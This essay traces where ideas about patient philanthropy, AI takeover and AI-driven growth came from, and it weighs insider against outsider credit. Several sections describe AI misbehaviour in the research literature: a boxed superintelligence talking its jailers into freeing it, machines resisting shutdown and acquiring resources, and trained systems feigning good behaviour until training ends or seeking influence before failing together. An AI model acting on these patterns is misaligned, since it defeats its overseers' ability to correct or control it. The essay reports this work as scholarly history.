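Here r is the real return on investment and g is the growth rate. η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. δ is pure time preference, or how much less people care about a benefit merely because it comes later.

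According to the equation, people may demand interest because they expect to be richer later or because they are impatient. Suppose that incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and that η is 1, so a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If nobody is impatient, interest is also 2 per cent. A donor who waits fifty years will have 2.7 times as much to give, but the recipients will also be 2.7 times richer, so the donor gains nothing by waiting. If impatience adds one percentage point, interest is 3 per cent and the donor will have about 4.4 times as much to give. Waiting then does about 1.6 times as much good, if the donor is not impatient too. Trammell claimed that the case for waiting depends on the part of the interest rate that comes from impatience, at least for donors who want to raise poor people's consumption.

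Ramsey's theory returned to public debate with the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Stern set pure time preference at only 0.1 per cent a year and concluded that very large investments against climate change would pay off. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that, by the same reasoning, people should save 97.5 per cent of their income. By December 2006, a commenter on Quiggin's *Reviewing the Stern Review again* (2006) had used the figure to ask whether Stern's defenders saved that much themselves.

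A standard formula in Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the same number. When η is 1, a household should spend a share of its wealth each year equal to δ. If its wealth earns 4 per cent and δ is 0.1 per cent, it spends 0.1 of every 4 it earns, or 2.5 per cent of its income, and saves the rest. If δ is zero, there is no best spending schedule. In December 2011, a reader of the charity evaluator GiveWell's blog raised a similar difficulty, calling it the Keeler–Cretin paradox: if investing for a year lets a health programme save more lives, the same will be true next year, so nobody ever spends the money.

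Shulman recalled that people in his circle often cited Stern and Dasgupta between about 2008 and 2012, and privately concluded that donors who cared about the long term should save unless the opportunities available now were astronomically good. They also saw that the advantage of saving would disappear once enough patient money entered the market. As evidence, he offered a blog post he wrote in 2012. Trammell read it and found only the claim that governments that did not discount the future would invest more. He pointed out that such governments might also redistribute more, so a donor with a fixed budget would still have to choose between investing and redistributing. Shulman answered that people had discussed the donor's case explicitly at the time, and that he had cited the post only to show that they had such considerations in mind.

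Cotton-Barratt partly supported Shulman's account. He remembered the researcher Paul Christiano making the point about pure time preference at a weekend event, perhaps in 2014. Christiano was certainly writing about the subject by then, since *The best reason to give later* (Christiano, 2013) refers to his earlier comparison of interest rates with the returns on good deeds. Shulman's account is believable because the ideas behind it were all in print by 2006, and applying them to a donor instead of a government is a small step. But nobody can check how precisely he and his friends put the argument. Trammell asked Shulman and Cotton-Barratt to post any other unpublished insights from before 2015, so that people who had not been there would not have to rediscover them.

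Hanson's published record is more complicated than Shulman suggested. While Hanson was still an assistant professor, someone on a mailing list argued for "charitable procrastination" because a donor can buy a cheap index fund and a poor recipient usually cannot, so a gift gains value while the donor holds it. Hanson was doubtful, and replied that poor people also lack cheap credit, so some would rather have the money at once, and a donor can hardly tell which ones.

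Robin Hanson later came to favor waiting to give. In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared compound interest to a hole in space that multiplies whatever people drop through it. His example was Benjamin Franklin's bequest of £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which grew 76-fold and 35-fold after inflation. Franklin was responding to a 1785 French satire that mocked American optimism through a character who leaves money to grow for five hundred years before it goes to charity. The idea of patient philanthropy therefore started at T0, with that satire.

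Dickens thought he had found Trammell's argument in *If More Now, Less Later*, another Overcoming Bias post, which Hanson wrote in April 2013. Hanson had previously said that donors should wait if interest rates were higher than growth rates, but he now thought interest rates only had to be positive. He reasoned that people who save must expect the money to help them more later than anything they could buy with it today. So if the recipients of charity save anything at all, a donor can help them more by investing on their behalf. He allowed for exceptions, such as times of unusual need or danger.

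Trammell replied that this was a different condition from his, and the equation supports him. In the example without impatience, the interest rate is positive but waiting still gains nothing. Hanson avoided that result by assuming that future recipients would be as needy as present ones. His older condition, that interest exceeds growth, was closer to Trammell's, because when η is 1 it holds only if people are impatient. Hanson's later version was therefore further from Trammell's argument than his earlier one, and he apparently didn't mention impatience in either.

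No one in the thread mentioned Dan Moller, a philosopher then at a bioethics institute at Johns Hopkins University. Moller (2006) had published the donor's version in *Should we let people starve – for now?* in July 2006, a few months before the Stern Review. He assumed that future lives count as much as present ones and that poor countries would still have people whom aid could save. If aid gets cheaper or invested money grows, then $100 will save more people later than it would now. He left open whether this would justify waiting for ever. He argued only that it does not obviously do so, since preventable deaths may become rare within a few centuries and a donor can have little confidence in a trust that is to pay out in a thousand years. He also considered the objection that people saved today make their country richer later. He replied that this is a reason against delay but may not outweigh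 the benefit of waiting.

Moller said he wanted to explain the argument, not vindicate it, but he left out little that a donor would need. Some insiders knew his paper, because MacAskill cites it in *When should an effective altruist donate*. Moller himself credited the philosopher Charles Landesman, who had asked in 1995 when a utilitarian should wind up a charitable trust.

Whether Trammell was first even with the narrower claim depends on whether talks and blog posts count. He gave a talk, *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History* (Trammell, 2019), in June 2019. Vivalt's post appeared by August 2019, when Marginal Revolution quoted part of it in *Eva Vivalt on Give Later* (2019). She argued that other people's impatience keeps returns above growth, so a donor who doesn't share it should invest. She added that none of her arguments were new.

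Trammell's later work is easier to credit. In his 2021 paper, a patient funder and an impatient one pay for the same public good. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. Apart from studies of bargaining, he knew of only one earlier paper on such games that even mentioned differences in patience. But economists had already established some of the background. Trammell cites work from 2005 which found that interest rates fall as patient people lend to impatient ones and come to control more of the market. Shulman remembered people saying something close to this in private a few years later.

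| Version of the claim | Earliest dated source found | Author's position |
|---|---|---|
| Money left to grow can do more for people later | French satire, 1785; Franklin's will, 1790 | Outside |
| A society that counts future people equally should save far more | Ramsey, 1928 | Outside |
| A donor who counts future lives equally can save more of them by investing first | Moller, July 2006 | Outside |
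| A patient donor gains by waiting because other people are impatient | Vivalt, by August 2019; recollections from 2008–12 | Economist close to effective altruism; insiders |
| When patient and impatient funders share a cause, the patient ones should at first spend nothing | Trammell, 2021 | Economist close to effective altruism |

The community gets more of the credit as the claim becomes more precise. This probably happens with many ideas, since precise claims tend to be recent and to come from people who already care about the question. Anyone tracing an idea should therefore settle on its wording before looking for sources, and choose the least detailed version that would have changed somebody's plans. For patient philanthropy that is Moller's version, because a donor who believed it would stop giving and start investing. Trammell's condition helps the donor judge whether the advice is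 right.

The person credited with an idea is not always the first to have had it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, describes patient philanthropy as investing money now and donating it much later, and names Trammell as its originator. Franklin did this in 1790, but Trammell gets the credit because effective altruists read his work.

### Discipline and network

Even when people agree on the date, they can disagree about whether the author was an outsider. Authors can be classified by the field in which they trained or held a post (the discipline rule) or by the people they worked and argued with when writing the text (the network rule). The two rules can give very different results, as they do for Bostrom, Hanson and Allan Dafoe.

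| Author and period | Discipline rule | Network rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, after he founded FHI in 2005 | Outside (philosophy) | Inside |
| Hanson in 1994, when he wrote about software copies of brains | Outside (economics) | Outside |
| Hanson from about 2006, as a blogger and debater | Outside (economics) | Mixed |
| Dafoe, after he set up FHI's AI governance programme in 2017 | Outside (political science) | Inside |

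Bostrom is the clearest case for the network rule. The EA Forum's page on macrostrategy calls him the pioneer of that field and credits FHI with making it a core area of research. Although he is a philosopher, he counts as an insider because he helped build the community.

Hanson is harder to classify. He debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about how suddenly AI might take off, and wrote for Overcoming Bias, the blog that FHI helped to start. Slate Star Codex's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013) describes him telling effective altruists at Berkeley that people who ignore ways to improve their giving only want to look good. But he was an economics professor at George Mason University, and his career did not depend on any safety organisation's approval. He learned about the community's questions from its members and was free to disagree with them, so "mixed" seems the fairest code, though neither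 MIRI nor the blog existed in 1994.

A paper that Dafoe wrote as an academic political scientist, before he had any connection to FHI, would count as outside under both rules. His papers from his time at FHI count as inside by network, even if he learned their main ideas as a student of international relations.

Each rule can produce a misleading total. AI safety had no degree courses of its own when most of these people trained, so nearly everybody in it came from some other discipline. Under the discipline rule, almost every idea therefore counts as coming from outside, except those of self-taught writers such as Yudkowsky. Under the network rule, by contrast, a community that hired every outsider with a good idea would appear to think of everything itself, because it would get credit for whatever its recruits wrote after they arrived.

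Both rules are still worth keeping because they are useful for different practical questions. Classifying people by discipline helps a funder decide whether to hire more economists. Classifying them by network helps show whether the community overlooks arguments that other people have already published, and the strict version of the outside share uses this rule. An idea from a political scientist at FHI is evidence that the community gains from hiring political scientists, but poor evidence that it ignores them.

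### The record for each case

A fair comparison between cases needs the same entries for each one. With patient philanthropy as the example, they look like this:

| Entry | What it records | Patient philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The wording, fixed before the search | A donor who counts future lives equally can save more of them by investing first |
| First statement | The earliest dated text that makes the argument | Moller, 2006 |
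| First full strategic argument | The first text that gives reasons, answers the main objections and says what to do | Moller, 2006, for aid to poor countries; Trammell, 2020, for philanthropy more generally |
| Adoption | When the core community began to fund, staff or plan around the idea | Partial: a neighbouring organisation, by November 2020 |
| Discipline at the time | The author's field | Philosophy; economics |
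| Network at the time | The author's ties to the community | Moller outside; Trammell mixed |

Trammell is in the third row because of *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), which covers a range of public goods, interest rates and costs.

The adoption entry is partial because Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on their giving and does not work mainly on AI. Its staff proposed a fund that would make a grant only when there was a strong case that giving was better than investing. They wrote in *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* that the idea came largely from Trammell's early research and a forum post by MacAskill. Founders Pledge later launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million.

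An adoption lag measures how long an argument was available before the community used it. The lag between Moller's paper and Founders Pledge's proposal is about fourteen years, but the proposal may not have come from the paper. Founders Pledge's staff did not name Moller among the people who had prompted them, and Trammell may have worked out his version without Moller. The record should therefore also include whether anyone in the community had read the argument, where evidence exists.

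A case should be coded "mixed" when insiders and outsiders wrote a text together, when an author was partly in the community, or when the only evidence for an earlier insider is someone's memory. Disagreement between the two rules is not enough to make a case mixed, because the record already shows both results. For patient philanthropy, the first statement is outside under either rule, while the narrower claim about impatience is mixed by network. Counting the mixed cases first as inside and then as outside gives a range for the outside share instead of a single figure.

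## Where the ideas about machines taking control came from

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors by improving machines a little every day, and he urged them to destroy every machine. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) put Butler first in a timeline of early arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Muehlhauser ran MIRI when he compiled the timeline, so the core safety community has known for years that some of its main ideas are older than it is. Four arguments about losing control now influence much of what the community does, and they have quite different histories.

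### The intelligence explosion

Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can. The new machine could design a better one still, and ability might soon rise far beyond the human level. People usually make a technology safe by correcting it after it fails. If ability rises quickly, there may be no time for corrections, so a planner who accepts the argument will want the first such machine to have the right aims before anyone switches it on.

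The source usually cited is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", which he had worked out in talks and drafts from 1962 onwards. But he had already made the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the next June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he thought, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

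He also thought it was especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers. He doubted that a mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to some critical size, so people would have only a short time between having no very good machines and having a great many excellent ones. He thought simulation would lengthen that period and let people adapt. This strategy consideration predates the founding of MIRI by more than forty years.

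Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He admitted that the value might be negative, since the machine might make humanity redundant. Good had now used the same argument first as a reason to stretch out the transition and then as a reason to hurry. A deliberation ladder starts with this kind of reversal.

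Two other mathematicians came close to this idea before him. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and eventually take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but he did not mention machines designing better machines. John von Neumann described that mechanism in lectures from 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". In the quoted passage, he gives no advice about what anyone should do.

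Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, was the next person to make it widely known, in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

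MIRI's first name, the Singularity Institute, is very clear evidence of adoption. The lag is about forty years if measured from the 1958 lecture, but throughout that time there was no community or organisation to adopt the idea. In 1970, Good had proposed an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

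Yudkowsky and Bostrom added most of the detail that plans depend on. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a book-length attempt to explain how to give a self-improving machine good aims. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how fast machine intelligence would rise, and whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate what happened to everyone else. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history from 2023, calls most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative. That description seems fair even for Good's work, since his argument takes up a paragraph in one paper and a page or two in the other.

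### Convergent instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. The instrumental goals that worry people are staying switched on, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. If the thesis is true, giving a powerful system a harmless task does not make it safe, and people cannot rely on being able to switch it off. Funders who believe the thesis therefore have reason to pay for research on systems that accept correction.

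Histories of the subject often go back to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that a machine may act too fast for its owner to intervene, so the owner had better be sure that it has the purpose he really wants. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

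These warnings are about stating a goal badly. Convergence is a different claim, because it would hold even for a perfectly stated goal. Wiener came closest to it when he said that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, but he gave no reason to expect that the slaves would all want the same things.

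Other early writers described machines that behaved as the thesis predicts. In 1970 Good suggested that a machine might choose its own operators and then replace them with robots, so that nobody could switch it off. Muehlhauser also lists a 1977 novel, *The Adolescence of P-1*, about a program that learns to protect itself and gather resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into computers. Each example describes one machine, so a reader could accept all three without concluding that nearly all machines would behave this way.

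The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the general argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) starts from the expected utility theorem in microeconomics. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent must act as if it gives every outcome a number and maximises the average, or else it can lose resources and get nothing in return. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, illustrates this with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person pays a dollar (an invented figure) for each move, after three moves they are back where they started and have lost three dollars.

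A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove flaws in how it makes decisions, so it should come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks, which judges every option by its current goals. Omohundro's example was a chess robot. It will rate being switched off very low, because it could then win no more games. It will guard its goal, because it would play less chess if the goal changed, and it will try to get more computers, because they would help it play better. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, including one from Carl Shulman, who pointed out that an agent in a conflict might deliberately add a desire for revenge to its goals, because a rival who knew about it would be afraid to attack.

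Almost every part of this argument was old. Von Neumann helped prove the theorem in the 1940s and lectured on machines that build better machines in the same decade, but he does not seem to have connected the two. The theorem is what Bostrom calls a "crucial consideration component". Economists had known it for sixty years but had no reason to ask what it implied about a chess robot. An economist could have told the AI safety community about the theorem, but someone had to be worried about AI before anyone would think to apply it to machines.

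Omohundro is hard to place in the network, and "mixed" is the right code. He ran his own company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), but according to its website, the Singularity Institute interviewed him in October 2007, a month before he posted the paper. He also credited Shulman in particular with comments that led to additions. Others adopted his ideas quickly. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists a 2010 paper by Shulman, published by MIRI, on what the drives imply for catastrophic risk. Bostrom's version followed in 2012, and he called Omohundro's papers pioneering.

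### Goals that a system learns in training

Wiener and Omohundro both wrote as if a machine's goal is whatever its builders put there. Modern systems get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the system scores well on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued that a system trained this way might pursue a goal of its own. They called the training objective the base objective and the system's own goal the mesa-objective.

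The goal a system learns can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a building where every correct address happens to have a blue door. A robot whose goal is to reach the address and one whose goal is to reach blue doors will earn identical scores until someone sends them to another building. Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about a system that understands it is in training. If its goal differs from the intended one and it wants to keep that goal, it has a reason to behave well until training is over.

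This means that even a perfect objective and a perfect test record would not guarantee that a system is safe. That is a reason to fund methods for looking inside trained systems, and to treat good behaviour before release as weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Their main parallel was evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, yet it produced people, who plan and want things but mostly do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Contraception is the standard example. Biologists had understood this for decades, and evolutionary psychologists called organisms "adaptation executers" rather than "fitness maximizers". Yudkowsky wrote about the distinction in 2007. By about 2016, on the reference site Arbital, he was using the name "optimization daemons" for unwanted goal-seeking processes that might arise inside an AI system.

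Economists study a similar problem, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer rewards what it can measure and an employee with other interests responds to the reward. Evolution is a better comparison, because training creates the AI's conflicting goal, while employees already have their own interests when they are hired.

Some older work in computer science came close to this idea. In 1951, Turing proposed teaching a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. He predicted that the machine would come to find other conditions desirable because they had always accompanied pleasure. The machine would then have a learned goal, which Turing saw as a convenience because the teacher would no longer need to "apply the cane". In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited one network for judging situations and used another to learn from its judgments.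 The creatures' goals came from a process that selected for something else, but like Turing, Ackley and Littman were not writing about danger.

Biologists were the first to claim that selection can produce creatures with goals of their own, but the earliest text to make this a claim about AI that would change someone's plans is probably Yudkowsky's. The full argument also came from inside the AI safety community, since Hubinger's co-author Scott Garrabrant worked at MIRI, so the lag before the community adopted it is close to zero.

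### Loss of control without a sudden takeover

Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured one fast-improving system taking control. The alternative is that many systems take over more and more of the world's decisions, at first with people's consent, until people can no longer take those decisions back. A planner who expects a single system to seize control should concentrate on whichever project is in the lead. If people are more likely to lose control gradually, how ordinary companies and governments use AI matters more, there may be years of warning, and one well-designed system will not be enough to keep people in control.

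Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, set out the alternative in two essays. *Takeoff Speeds* (February 2018) argued that before very powerful AI systems arrive, somewhat weaker ones will already have transformed the economy. His testable definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

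*What Failure Looks Like* (March 2019) described two ways AI development could go badly. In the first, training makes systems very good at whatever people can measure. They reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or persuade people without helping them find out what is true. Society gradually loses the ability to notice the difference or do anything about it. In the second, some systems learn to seek influence, for reasons that Hubinger and his co-authors explained three months later. These systems behave well while doing so helps them gain influence, until a war or some other shock causes many of them to fail at once. This failure may be sudden, but it follows a long build-up.

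Hanson had argued against the idea of a sudden takeover a decade earlier, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected progress to be spread over many firms that trade with and copy each other, so that no single project would outrun the rest of the world. He gave this largely as a reason to worry less. Christiano accepted a similar picture of the economy but explained how people could still lose control of the future. Hanson therefore contributed part of Christiano's idea, and counts as mixed by network.

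The idea of handing over control is much older than either. Butler's machines gain the upper hand "in the course of ages". Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 text by a writer named Cade, who describes a modern-looking mechanism. Cade argued that a government that restricts what its intelligent machine may know will get bad advice, while one that doesn't will in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment. But a nation led by such a machine would come to dominate the others, so sooner or later somebody will build one, and the rest must then hand over control themselves or submit. Cade thought this would end in a single worldwide dictatorship, which is closer to Bostrom's picture than to Christiano's, although the steps towards it are voluntary and no machine has to seize power.

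Cotra's and Baumann's remarks in Daniel's 2020 thread show that the community was taking scenarios with many AI systems seriously by then, at most two years after Christiano's first essay and 54 years after Cade. The community had existed for twenty of those 54 years. Later arguments about gradual disempowerment develop the economic side further.

Of the four cases, this is the best evidence of narrow attention. Muehlhauser had found Cade's text by 2012, and he filed it under a heading about an arms race that speeds up machine takeover and leads to a single world power. That heading is a reasonable summary of how Cade's story ends, but it leaves out the voluntary surrender, which looks like the most useful part now. When a reader asked whether the history had been worth compiling, Muehlhauser replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, and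 that he had not found one. His reply could be used to argue that the field is mature, but a person who reads old books with one scenario in mind may well miss the other ideas in them.

### The four records

| Entry | Intelligence explosion | Convergent instrumental goals | Learned goals | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Machines that design better machines could improve explosively, so they need the right aims | Almost any final goal favours self-protection and gaining resources | Training an AI on one objective can give it a different goal | Competition can make people hand control to machines, with no seizure |
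| First statement | Good, 1959 | Omohundro, 2007 | Yudkowsky, about 2016 | Cade, 1966 |
| First full strategic argument | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007 | Hubinger and co-authors, 2019 | Christiano, 2018–19 |
| Adoption | About 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 | By 2020 |
| First author by discipline | Outside (statistics) | Outside (computer science) | Inside (self-taught) | Outside |
| First author by network | Outside | Mixed | Inside | Outside |

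The third and fourth columns are the least certain. An earlier text on learned goals could easily turn up in biology or computer science, and someone who insists that control must stay divided among many systems would credit Christiano instead of Cade.

This account may also omit earlier insiders. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others discussed such ideas in the 1990s on a mailing list called Extropians, which began in 1991. Muehlhauser wrote that the early discussions were private and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. He collected the posts from 1998 onwards, and a reader who copied the archive also found some from 1996 and 1997. If a subscriber worked out Omohundro's argument in 1994, the evidence may be in someone's old email.

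## Where the ideas about growth and human economic power came from

David Ricardo asked what would happen to workers if machines could replace them in 1821, nearly two centuries before Yudkowsky founded MIRI. John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief later predicted that machines would take over most human work. The core safety community therefore had a long literature to draw on when it began to think about growth, wages and human influence. Turning economic models of wages into advice about AI was a separate step, and the people who did it were not always economists.

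### Explosive growth

World output grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. If AI raised that to 30 or 40 per cent, governments would have only months to make decisions that now take them years, and the first country to grow that fast could soon have an economy several times the size of its rivals'. A planner who expects this should want the necessary institutions in place before the growth starts.

An early model of how it could happen is in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He began with a standard production function, a formula that converts an economy's inputs into its output:

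Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson set α at 0.25, so doubling the number of workers raises output by about 19 per cent. He set β at 0.5 and γ at only 0.02.

People can use this year's output to build more factories and computers, but they can't use it to build more workers, so slow population growth holds everything else back. Hanson removed this limit by letting L include machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. Before such machines are worth buying, the economy's steady growth rate is

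g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the population growth rate, and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson used 1 per cent for a and 1.5 per cent for h, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 per cent. The numerator is then about 2.1 and the denominator 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years.

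Once machines can do all the work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. The numerator rises to about 10.4, because more than a quarter of the economy's inputs now get cheaper as fast as computers do. The denominator falls to 0.23, because people can reinvest output in almost every input. Growth therefore rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

Hanson considered these assumptions conservative. When he reserved some jobs for people by leaving α at 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time was still only 27 months. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to make growth accelerate without limit.

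Hanson was then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, funded by a grant from a health foundation. He had announced a first version on the Extropians mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). Yudkowsky replied the next day that he might find Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security more convincing, and that it used essentially the same assumptions. So Yudkowsky knew the growth argument about two years before he founded MIRI.

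Academic economists came to the subject later and were more cautious. In 2015, William Nordhaus of Yale tested economic data for signs of an approaching "singularity" in growth and concluded that none was near. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones studied what happens when AI automates research as well as production. They noted that singularities and superintelligence were already popular topics in "the machine intelligence community", so part of their question came from people who worked on AI. Their main addition was a reason for doubt, the suggestion that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

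Suppose, for example, that a new drug needs nine years of laboratory work and a one-year trial. If AI cut the laboratory work to nothing, the drug would arrive ten times faster, but even a perfect AI could not speed it up further without a shorter trial.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy brought such models into the community's planning. In 2021 he published a report on whether advanced AI could push the growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, and in 2023 he modelled how quickly AI itself might improve. The most recent work in this line is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They study a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. In their basic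 model the loop sustains itself, with no extra researchers or chips, if

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new improvements. It is usually well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. The second is the effect of algorithms on what AI can do, and the third is the effect of AI's abilities on the pace of improvement. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, and progress slows down. If the third value rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and progress would speed up by itself.

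Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines may never produce Good's intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements rises quickly enough. By their rough estimate, this self-improvement would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising. They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

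Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. The other seven authors have posts at Stanford, Virginia, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, MIT and Yale. One of them, Philip Trammell, wrote the papers on patient philanthropy and also works at the research group Epoch AI. METR funded some of the work, and all nine belong to the new Elasticity Institute. The paper would count as outside under the discipline rule and as mixed under the network rule.

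Building the growth model didn't require being part of the AI safety community. Hanson explained what the model implied for wages and output, but Davidson worked out how a funder worried about AI should use it.

### An economy of copied minds

One way to build a machine that can do any human job is to copy a human. The roboticist Hans Moravec described how in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Pattern Identity* retells his scenario, in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres and build a three-dimensional chemical map. A computer simulates that layer, the surgeon removes it, and the two continue until the whole mind runs on the computer. Moravec did not expect brain copying to be the quickest route to intelligent machines, and in his 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he called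 the direct imitation of nervous systems very slow.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed the opposite, that people would learn to copy brains before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. He called such a copy an upload. A copy of a trained worker needs no upbringing or education, so the number of trained workers can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

He illustrated this with an uploaded contract lawyer who makes copies of herself. To use invented numbers, suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year. The upload needs $10,000 a year for running costs and repayments on her hardware, and considers life worth living on a further $5,000, so she can keep making copies until the wage falls to $15,000. Even if every other upload refuses to be copied, she can fill the profession by herself. Most contract lawyers will then be copies of her, and most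 of the original ones will have lost their jobs.

Hanson expected natural selection among uploads. Those who like making copies would soon outnumber those who don't, so most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. He still thought total wealth should rise, so he advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than delay or segregate them. He expanded on this in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a population made up mostly of short-lived copies of a few unusually productive people. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he told engineers to expect a bigger break with the past than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

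This time an economist, Hanson, supplied both the model and the strategy. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical report on brain emulation at FHI in 2008, fourteen years after Hanson's article, but MIRI had existed for only eight of those years. Hanson's argument also applies to AI systems that nobody made by scanning a brain. Companies can run many copies of such a system, and wages would fall for the same reasons.

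Hanson is a less typical outsider than this suggests, because his article appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine from the same circle as the Extropians mailing list. If the Extropians were the community's first members, both of his arguments would count as coming from inside the community, judged by his network.

### Human influence without human labour

In Hanson's growth model, people could get richer while their wages collapsed, provided they kept a constant share of the economy's capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could still lose their influence over society in that case. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company. They also influence them without trying, because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence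 may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it disappear.

The argument starts with the economy. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that don't. The change may start early, since few people will train for a job they expect AI to take over.

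In the milder outcome, people remain well off but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

The argument about culture comes from the study of cultural evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas often spread, but an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little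 harm, but it persisted partly because models can easily reproduce it.

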